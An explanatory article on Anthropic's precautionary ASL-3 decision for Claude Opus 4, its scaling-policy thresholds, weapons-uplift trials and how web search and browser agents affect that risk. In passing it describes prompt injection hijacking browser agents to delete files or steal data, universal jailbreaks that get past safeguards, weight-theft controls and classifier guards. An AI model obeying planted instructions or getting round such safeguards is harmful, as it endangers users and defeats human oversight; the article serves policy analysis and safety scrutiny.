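# Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4 and what it disclosed about Claude with web access

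## Background: Anthropic's safety levels and Claude's access to the web

Claude is a family of AI models, and a chat assistant of the same name, from the American company Anthropic. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter protections than any earlier Claude model had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the stricter protections.

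Two months before that release, Claude had gained the ability to search the web. Search lets a language model look up current pages, compare them and write up the results with links, instead of answering only from what it learned in training. Some information relevant to such weapons is public, so the two developments together raise the questions of how much web access adds to the help a model can give and whether Anthropic has published enough for an outsider to tell.

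### The policy, its thresholds and its safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the protections a model must have based on its capabilities. Anthropic first issued it in September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether a model meets the policy's conditions. The company promises an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only procedure.

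A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which existing protections are no longer sufficient. The protections come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic (2023) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. The first version of the policy applied "ASL-3" to both models and safeguards. Since October 2024 the term has referred only to safeguards, so saying that Claude Opus 4 runs under ASL-3 describes how Anthropic protects the model without establishing what it can do.

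Each level requires deployment measures against misuse by users and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). ASL-2, the baseline in 2025, requires Anthropic to train its models to refuse harmful requests, run automated detection of misuse, enforce a usage policy and keep out opportunistic thieves. Under ASL-3, the deployment measures must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question, and the security measures must protect the weights from most attackers short of a state that targets the company specifically.

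The relevant threshold is CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds make or acquire CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic worded it in two ways in the same document. The summary table uses "create/obtain and deploy", while the detailed appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with a single stage would meet the appendix's version. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it was unsure where to set the line. It keeps a confidential list of the specific capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, so an outside reader cannot check a model against the working definition.

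Anthropic must show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold or else treat it as though it had crossed. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which it cannot rule out the risk even though a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), and the vocabulary changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons, which other Anthropic documents call CB-1 and CB-2. The non-novel threshold still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for that threshold.

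Most of the public evidence about these thresholds comes from system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and the release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 covers the tests that the RSP calls for. It also covers tests of usage-policy violations, computer use, coding, and the models' own tendencies to misbehave. Developers write system cards about their own products, and Anthropic removes details it considers sensitive.

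Many of these tests try to estimate uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose novices score 20 out of 100 on a written plan when they have only a search engine, and 50 when they also have a model. The uplift is 2.5 as a ratio and 30 points as a difference. The two figures can give different impressions. For example, a rise from 2 to 6 triples the score but adds only 4 points, and the resulting plan is still useless.

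### What counts as "without the model"

Uplift depends on what the person without the model is allowed to use. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but start without specialised expertise. The 2023 policy named search engines and textbooks as examples of the baseline. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts harm relative to a world where attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023.

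The baseline therefore already includes ordinary web search. If Claude finds a page that a person could have found with a search engine in 2023, that alone adds nothing to the measured risk. The measured risk increases only if Claude achieves something with the page that the person would not have managed alone.

Anthropic fixed the baseline date to measure how much risk the current generations of models create. In 2023 it also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model does not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable. Without a rule like this, each new model would be compared with a world that already had the previous one, and a large total increase in risk could go unnoticed because each step was small.

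Anthropic concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice. A volunteer in a 2025 trial searches the web of 2025, where search engines show AI-written summaries. The company has also described the baseline in slightly different ways. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote of help that is "additive" to what is possible without large language models. A footnote to the novel-weapons threshold in the 2026 policy instead sets the baseline as a world with the best AI models of 2023, when capable chatbots were already public. Read literally, the 2023 baseline would count all the help from a paper published in 2025 as Claude's contribution, even though anyone with a search engine could now find that paper too.

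A more important problem for web access is that a model could pass or fail the CBRN-3 assessment without anyone learning how much search contributed. The RSP compares the model, with whatever tools the testers give it, to a person with 2023 resources. Measuring the web's contribution would require testing the same model on the same tasks with and without search. The policy requires Anthropic to consider a realistic attacker's resources and includes tool use among the abilities to bring out in testing, but it does not require that comparison.

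### How Claude reaches the web

Claude has three main ways of using the web, and they differ in how much of the work the user hands over.

When a user asks a question in an ordinary conversation and the model determines that current information would help, web search lets it write a query, read the results and answer in a few paragraphs with citations. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) presents this as a replacement for finding search results oneself. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Web Search Functionality for Claude Models*, the version developers use through Anthropic's programming interface (API) can also run several searches in a row, refining each query based on the previous one. Developers can cap the number of searches and allow or block particular domains.

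Research is a separate feature for larger questions. According to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), the user asks a question and Claude runs a series of searches, choosing after each one what to look into next, then returns a longer cited answer within minutes. It can search the user's email, calendar and documents in Google Workspace as well as the public web. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic adds research tool, Google Workspace integration to Claude* (2025) also describes running multiple searches for a single answer as the distinguishing feature.

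Neither launch post includes the number of pages Claude reads in each case. In *Claude can now search the web*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that Anthropic had disclosed little about how search worked. Within weeks, the two features became harder to tell apart. On 2 May 2025, Willison (2025) relayed an Anthropic employee's announcement that web search now included "light Research" and would adjust its depth to the question. Users could also paste a link and have Claude fetch the page. A test report that mentions only "web search" may therefore refer to one query or to a short investigation.

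Web search and Research retrieve text and write about it, while a browser agent can also act on websites, for example by submitting a form or booking a meeting. Claude for Chrome is an extension for Google's browser that runs in a side panel, keeps track of what is open in the browser, and carries out tasks there with the user's permission, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users* (2025). The user sets a goal, and the model reads, clicks and types its way through pages until it has finished or needs to ask the user something. Anthropic staff had used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings and draft email replies. The company had offered developers a more general ability to operate a computer since October 2024.

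The releases came close together. The dates below follow the launch posts, Willison's note and the news index of Anthropic.

| Date | Release | First users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | Web search | Paying users in the United States |
| 15 April 2025 | Research, in early beta | Subscribers to the Max, Team and Enterprise plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil |
| 2 May 2025 | Web search with "light Research" | Paying users worldwide |
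| 7 May 2025 | Web search on the API | Developers |
| 27 May 2025 | Web search on every plan | All users, including those on the free plan |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 1,000 Max subscribers |

Paying customers and developers already had web search when Claude Opus 4 was released. Free users got it the following week, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings web search to free Claude users* confirms.

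### Three risks that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "AI with web access" often run together three dangers that involve different culprits and call for different tests.

One risk is hazardous retrieval, in which a user wants dangerous information and the assistant finds public material, selects from it and assembles it into something usable. The user is the adversary, and the harm comes later, from what the user does with the information, so uplift is the natural measure.

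Prompt injection has a different victim: the user, who may be innocent. The attacker plants text in a page, email or document to make the assistant act against the user's instructions. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic compared such attacks to phishing. Thurrott's *Anthropic Brings Claude to Chrome in Early Preview* includes the company's warning that hijacked agents could delete files, steal data or make financial transactions. Testers measure how often planted instructions succeed, but a low success rate is not evidence of what the assistant would do for a user with bad intentions.

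The remaining danger is harmful action, where the assistant itself does damage online, for instance by placing a fraudulent order or breaking into an account. The cause may be a malicious user's request, a planted instruction or the model's own mistake. Harmful action requires a system that can act on websites, and web search and Research cannot.

The discussion below focuses on the question of hazardous retrieval. It covers the other two questions where a browser agent's tests bear on the first, or where a reader might mistake a result about hijacking for one about dangerous knowledge.

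### Why assembled information can matter more than single facts

An assistant that only repeats public pages may still add danger, because separate public facts can be of little use until someone puts them together. Grafting an apple tree is a harmless example. Apple seeds do not grow into copies of the parent, so a beginner who wants a second tree like an old one has to join a cutting from it to another tree's roots. This involves cutting the wood in winter while the tree is dormant, keeping it cold and damp, joining it in spring with the thin green layers under the bark of both pieces lined up, and sealing the join. All of these instructions are public, but a beginner who knows only one of them still can't graft the tree.

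The pages also seem to contradict one another. Some recommend using fresh wood in late summer because they describe a different method, called budding, and a beginner who mixes the two will probably lose the cutting. Others warn against storing the wood next to fruit in the refrigerator, since ripening apples give off a gas that can damage the buds. Someone who has never heard of that problem will not search for it. A person who discovers in May that the cutting should have been taken in January has to wait most of a year to try again.

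An assistant that reads these pages, notices that two of them describe different methods, and puts the steps on a calendar reveals no secret. But it removes most of the ways a beginner fails, and if the graft dies anyway, the beginner can describe what happened and ask why. The assistant cannot give the beginner a steady hand with the knife, and it may introduce errors that a beginner would struggle to catch.

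Anthropic reached a similar view of weapons after consulting specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It concluded that making them requires knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the ways a model could contribute involve helping with long processes over repeated exchanges, so Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 deployment measures to stop a user from extracting a single commonly available fact. In the safeguards report, Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

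That expectation fits a conversation in which the user asks each question in turn. With Research, one request sets off many searches and returns a document that might otherwise have taken many questions to build. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short session and then carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely than harm through sustained advice and provisionally left it out of its primary analysis, but said it could not be confident about how likely it was.

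## The May 2025 decision and what became of it

### How Anthropic arrived at ASL-3

The decision about Claude Opus 4 began with Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous leading model. Anthropic judged that 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to run under ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work, and people who used it in trials of such tasks got some uplift. Anthropic expected that its models would soon be near or past the threshold.

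After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted the protections running before they became necessary. It also expected the first version to need repairs and wanted to start making them early.

Anthropic chose ASL-3 as a precaution, so Opus 4's launch under it is weak evidence of what the model can do. The test results are better evidence. Opus 4 clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, with an uplift ratio of 2.53 in one planning trial, and several outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. In the system card, Anthropic cited stronger results on virus acquisition tasks, more concerning behaviour in sessions with expert testers, and better use of tools in long, multi-step work. Of these reasons,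 tool use is the most closely related to web access, but Anthropic did not say there which tools it meant.

Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next tier up. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes that have moderate resources and expert teams. Anthropic's working definition is a model that would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The company was satisfied that Opus 4 fell short of CBRN-4, but could not rule out that it had reached CBRN-3.

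Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic determined that its improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was smaller than Opus 4's, did not require ASL-3. Both models went through the same process, so comparing them is more informative than looking at the ASL-3 label alone. The comparison shows that Anthropic's tests could still distinguish a model it was willing to clear from one it was not.

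### Why "not ruled out" differs from "crossed"

To clear a model for ASL-2, Anthropic has to map the most likely ways someone could misuse it and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills this misuse would require. Its researchers must also try to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without safety training and the kinds of tools and prompting a realistic attacker would have. Finally, they informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

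Tests for this purpose are often rule-out evaluations, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above it. Suppose Anthropic believes that any model able to give dangerous help would score at least 50 out of 100 on some quiz. A score of 40 would then rule out the danger, but a score of 70 would leave the question open, because a model could know the answers and still be of little use to someone trying to carry out the work.

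To clear a model under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic must also find it unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These are improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to a finished model, such as better prompts or software that lets it work through many steps. A model could therefore be below the threshold today but too close to it to qualify for ASL-2.

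A search tool is arguably one of these enhancements, since a user can connect one to a model after training. The policy thus gives Anthropic a reason to be cautious about search even when a model looks safe without it. However, the margin has no fixed size. Anthropic dropped an earlier numerical buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

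Anthropic was therefore reporting that it no longer had enough evidence to show that Opus 4 was safe. Some of its public statements were less guarded. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Kaplan's statement is compatible with the official position, because a model can be more helpful than its predecessors without giving the "significant" help that defines the threshold.

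Anthropic called the ASL-3 measures precautionary and provisional. It said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

### Who made the decision

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, described its findings in a capability report. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed the report and produced a written critique. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the final decision. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.

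Under the policy, the two officials share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the decision about a particular model. Anthropic must also notify a US government body if a model requires more than ASL-2.

The testers worked with several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Some were helpful-only models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so as a precaution Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores that any snapshot had achieved. The public system card gives results for the final, released model unless otherwise noted. The decision-makers may therefore have seen higher scores than the public did.

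This procedure includes an internal challenge, which is better than leaving the judgement to the team that ran the tests. But the reviewers and both decision-makers work for the company that was waiting to release the model. Outsiders can more easily check that the steps took place than find out whether the critics raised a serious objection or how the chief executive answered it.

### Protecting the model's weights

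The security half of ASL-3 aims to prevent theft of the weights, since a thief could run Opus 4 without Anthropic's filters or monitoring and connect it to any search tool. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. The least conventional one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a slow enough connection would give the company time to notice a theft, although Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. About 5.2% of staff worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the policy expected. The standard is meant to protect against activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted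 campaigns by states. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and states that specifically target Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the policy to also exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state.

### Whether Anthropic kept its earlier promises

Supporters of the decision, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that a company that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably act too late. They also argued that a company whose protections never turn out to be unnecessary is probably adding too few. On this view, returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 after further study would have been a sign that the policy worked.

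The text of the policy supports them on the principle, but it makes the decision look less voluntary than Anthropic's launch announcement did. The announcement presented ASL-3 as a step taken "proactively", under a policy that allows Anthropic to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. But the policy also treats a model that Anthropic cannot clear as having crossed the threshold, so ASL-3 became mandatory once the company concluded that it could not clearly rule out the risk. The voluntary part was the early preparation, which may be why Anthropic had the protections ready when its rules required them.

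#### The promise to define ASL-4

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely, whose article also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked.

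The policy documents support much of Lovely's complaint. Version 2.2 includes CBRN-4, a threshold that Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 protections. It doesn't describe those protections, and has only a note that Anthropic plans to do so in a future update, so an outsider could not have looked up what ASL-4 would involve. When Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, it meant that the model was below that threshold.

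Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level of capability thresholds before reaching the previous one on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. It explained that the thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

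"Quietly" is a fair description of how Anthropic did this, but the change was not secret. The change log at the back of the policy records the decision and the reason for it. Anthropic's web page summarising each version mentions the new commitment in its entry for the same date, but not the one it replaced. Lovely later added a note to the article acknowledging that the company had discussed the change in a linked document.

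One commenter on the forum wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it was applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having found that the model had reached that level. The distinction matters little to either side. The promise was no longer in force by May 2025, so Anthropic did not break the rules it had then. And if the original promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic knew what the next level required before building models that might need it, the same reasoning applies to a model that the company cannot rule out needing ASL-3.

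Anthropic told Lovely that it could not update its policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. This is a real constraint, but Anthropic designed the process and can remove a promise while following it. Lovely also pointed out that a breach of the policy carries no penalty beyond damage to Anthropic's reputation.

#### The change to the security standard

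Another comment under the article described the 14 May amendment as a quiet weakening of the security requirements. Anthropic called it a minor revision. Before the amendment, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Under the new definition, a sophisticated insider is any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. The person needs no special skill or foreign backing, so an ordinary engineer whose job involves those systems would qualify.

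Anthropic argued that the dangers behind CBRN-3 require many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It said a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field, would provide that access more readily than theft of the model's weights. Anthropic added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic gave no number. In its report on activating ASL-3 later that month, Anthropic also wrote that stolen weights would give a thief the persistent, unrestricted access central to its threat model.

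These statements can both be true if theft is unlikely but would be serious. Even so, the standard no longer covers the people best placed to commit the theft, which is hard to call a minor change. In practice, the requirement for a second person's approval still restrains those employees. The amendment reduced what Anthropic promises about them, but there is no public evidence that it also reduced what the company does.

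A later post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, raises the question of who counts as an insider. Companies such as Amazon and Google also operate systems that process Claude's weights. Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from these companies' staff unless they count as insiders, in which case the exclusion covers anyone with the right access. The post calls it a "big stretch" to count them as insiders. The policy's wording also suggests they are not, because the footnote defining insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees". Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. These would reduce the risk but would not settle whether Anthropic's promise covers its partners' staff.

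### Version 3.0 and the new thresholds

The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's earlier statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

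The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally because of a collective action problem: if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

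Concern about competitors shapes the whole policy in version 3.0, but it had a smaller role when Opus 4 came out. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

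This change revived the dispute in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One of Calvin's grievances was the new policy, which he said abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei responded with a list of costly choices, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had been costly, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

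Calvin is right about the general commitment to pause. His description fits less well for weapons that people with basic training might make, because Anthropic has promised to keep up ASL-3 protections against those whatever its competitors do. The protections include classifier guards at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones. These guards are separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons content. The table compares the thresholds before and after the rewrite.

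| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training | CBRN-3: significant help to make or acquire and use CBRN weapons | CB-1: significant help to make or acquire and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic's own commitment | ASL-3 protections | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Groups with more resources | CBRN-4: substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes | CB-2: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons |
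| Anthropic's own commitment | ASL-4 expected, but not yet described | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |

CB-1 is narrower than CBRN-3 because it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and adds a condition about the scale of the damage. A model that helped a novice make a weapon with little potential for catastrophe might meet the old wording but not the new one.

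CB-2 has also changed since the rewrite. In early 2026, it concerned novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since the revision of 26 May 2026, consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 have been enough. The current wording also defines the required help more precisely, as letting a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Because the weapon can now be less extreme but the expert the model replaces must be rarer, it is hard to say whether the threshold has become easier or harder to reach.

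### How a provisional measure became permanent

Anthropic kept ASL-3 for its stronger models after Opus 4. In February 2026 it published its first *Risk Report*, which the new policy requires and which assesses all its models together. The *Risk Report* identifies Sonnet 4 as the most capable model under ASL-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the most capable under ASL-3. This implies that the models between them in ability, including Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, were also under ASL-3.

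In the summary of that report, Anthropic no longer described the protections as precautionary or provisional. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, and it rated the overall risk there as low but with substantial uncertainty. For non-novel weapons, it rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". This rating takes the protections into account, so it does not show whether Opus 4.6 would meet the CB-1 threshold without them. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that the model has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge but did not state whether it meets the threshold.

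Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed, again as a precaution, to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

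By August 2026 the protections were still in use, but Anthropic had loosened some of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Access versus catastrophe* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred fields such as virology.

A more serious qualification emerged the same month, in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to the newer Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed there that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also downgraded its own February verdict. An unfiltered channel of that size is difficult to reconcile with a promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections, even though contractors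 are not the general public and ASL-3 has always allowed exemptions for users Anthropic has vetted.

### Whether Opus 4 ever received a final verdict

Anthropic does not appear to have published a final determination on whether Opus 4 crossed CBRN-3. The system card, last corrected in September 2025, still has the original statement that Anthropic has "not yet determined" the answer. The policy history on Anthropic's website, which had entries up to May 2026, includes the finding about Opus 4.6 and AI research but no equivalent finding about Opus 4 and weapons. Anthropic did not return to the question in the summary of its February 2026 Risk Report either.

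A plausible explanation is that a verdict would have made little practical difference to Anthropic. Stronger models soon succeeded Opus 4, so there was little to gain from showing that it fell below the threshold. A finding that it had crossed the threshold would not have changed its protections, because it already had them. After February 2026, the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections made the answer matter even less to the company. But a verdict with reasons would have helped outsiders interpret the May 2025 test results, including those from trials where people had access to search. Without one, they cannot tell whether those results came from a model just below Anthropic's threshold or just above it.

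Anthropic went further than "cannot rule out" in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the company's most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to malicious actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the filing itself would be better evidence. The quoted sentence names no model and does not specify how skilled the malicious actors are, whereas CBRN-3 concerns people with basic training. Companies also have legal reasons to describe risks broadly in such filings. The statement concerns Anthropic's most capable models more than a year after Opus 4, and it does not establish whether Opus 4 reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

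## Human trials in which participants could use Claude's Research tool

Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked groups of people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and some without. The trial measured what people achieved with the model, which is closer to the wording of the CBRN-3 threshold than most tests in the system card, which measure what a model knows or can do alone. Such trials were rare at the time. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

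### The acquisition-planning trial

Anthropic recruited outside participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply people for AI projects. Participants were placed in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a weapon. The control group had only "basic internet resources". The other groups had the same resources plus Claude, either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed. They could also use Research and extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Anthropic allowed any software but gave no advice on tools, so participants may have used Research heavily or not at all. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

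The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic gave the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant made critical failures, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude made substantially fewer than the control group. In describing a later trial, Anthropic wrote that even one such failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, so a plan that scored 63% would probably still fail.

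Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would add significant risk. Anthropic considers writing a plan a much weaker test than carrying it out, because the planner doesn't have to obtain materials, learn laboratory technique or persist through setbacks, but it applied similar limits to the result to be conservative. It concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold and that Opus 4 was too close to it to rule out.

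### How close Opus 4 came to the limits

The table converts the limits into scores, using the control group's 25% as the starting point.

| | Average score | Ratio to control | Points above control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13) | 1 | 0 |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11) | 1.70 | 17 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% (± 13) | 2.53 | 38 |
| Limit of acceptable uplift | 70% | 2.8 | 45 |
| Perfect score | 100% | 4.0 | 75 |
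| Bar for significant added risk | 125% | 5 | 100 |

Dividing the rounded scores gives 2.52 and 1.68, so Anthropic presumably worked out its ratios before rounding.

Opus 4 scored 7 points below the acceptable limit. No one could have reached the bar of 5 times the control average, because a perfect plan would have scored only 4 times that average. The control group would have had to average 20% or less to put the bar within reach. In the same card, Anthropic describes human uplift trials as typical of rule-in evaluations, the harder tests meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. This trial's ratio could not have shown that Claude had crossed one, however well Claude performed.

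The alternative bar, a raw uplift of 0.8, is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not define the term in its account of the trial. If raw uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, Opus 4 reached 0.38 out of a possible 0.75, so this bar was also impossible to reach. If it is the score of the group with Claude, the bar was 80% and Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the same 63% would have been exactly 2.8 times its score. In a group of 8 to 10 people, one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have brought the average down to that level.

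Anthropic didn't define "±" there either. At the ends of the stated ranges, the ratio for Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), but these extremes are unlikely because both averages would have to be wrong in opposite directions at once. If "±" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants differed from one another, a rough calculation for groups this small puts the true ratio between 1.7 and 3.8. If it is a 95% margin of error on each average, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4.

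On either reading, people with Opus 4 and its tools wrote better plans than people without them, but the trial cannot establish whether the true uplift was above or below 2.8. Anthropic's conclusion that it could not rule out the risk was therefore fair. The missing definition of "±" matters more for Sonnet 4. If it means the standard deviation, the range for that model is about 1.1 to 2.6, which is under the limit. If it means a margin of error, the range extends to about 3.0, and the trial alone would not have cleared the model. Anthropic had other evidence on Sonnet 4, although Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions how well the company's evaluations as a whole support its ASL-3 decision.

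The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic called the results initial and planned more testing, but did not expect the testing to change its decision. The system card's change log, with entries up to September 2025, lists no such follow-up.

### What came from the model and what came from Research

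Both groups could search the web, so the trial compared people who searched for themselves with people who could also delegate the work to Claude. The 38-point gain is the combined effect of the knowledge Claude absorbed in training, its ability to reason about participants' plans and answer follow-up questions, and its use of Research to find and read pages for them.

Suppose another group had used Opus 4 with both web search and Research switched off. If that group had scored 55%, Claude's own web access would have accounted for 8 of the 38 points. If it had scored 35%, web access would have accounted for 28. The published results fit both possibilities equally well. Switching off Research for risky topics would achieve little in the first case but would remove most of the added danger in the second.

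That group would still have had a browser, so its members could have looked up pages themselves and pasted them into the conversation, as someone with a stolen copy of the model could. The comparison would thus isolate what Claude adds by doing the searching, which Anthropic controls by deciding whether to offer a tool.

The trial also lacked a control group with ordinary search and more time. The Research tool can do in minutes what might take a person days, and two days is a short deadline for someone starting from nothing. If the tool mainly saves time, a control group with several weeks might have done as well. In Anthropic's threat model, an attacker has up to a year, so an advantage that disappears after a month would matter less than the trial suggests.

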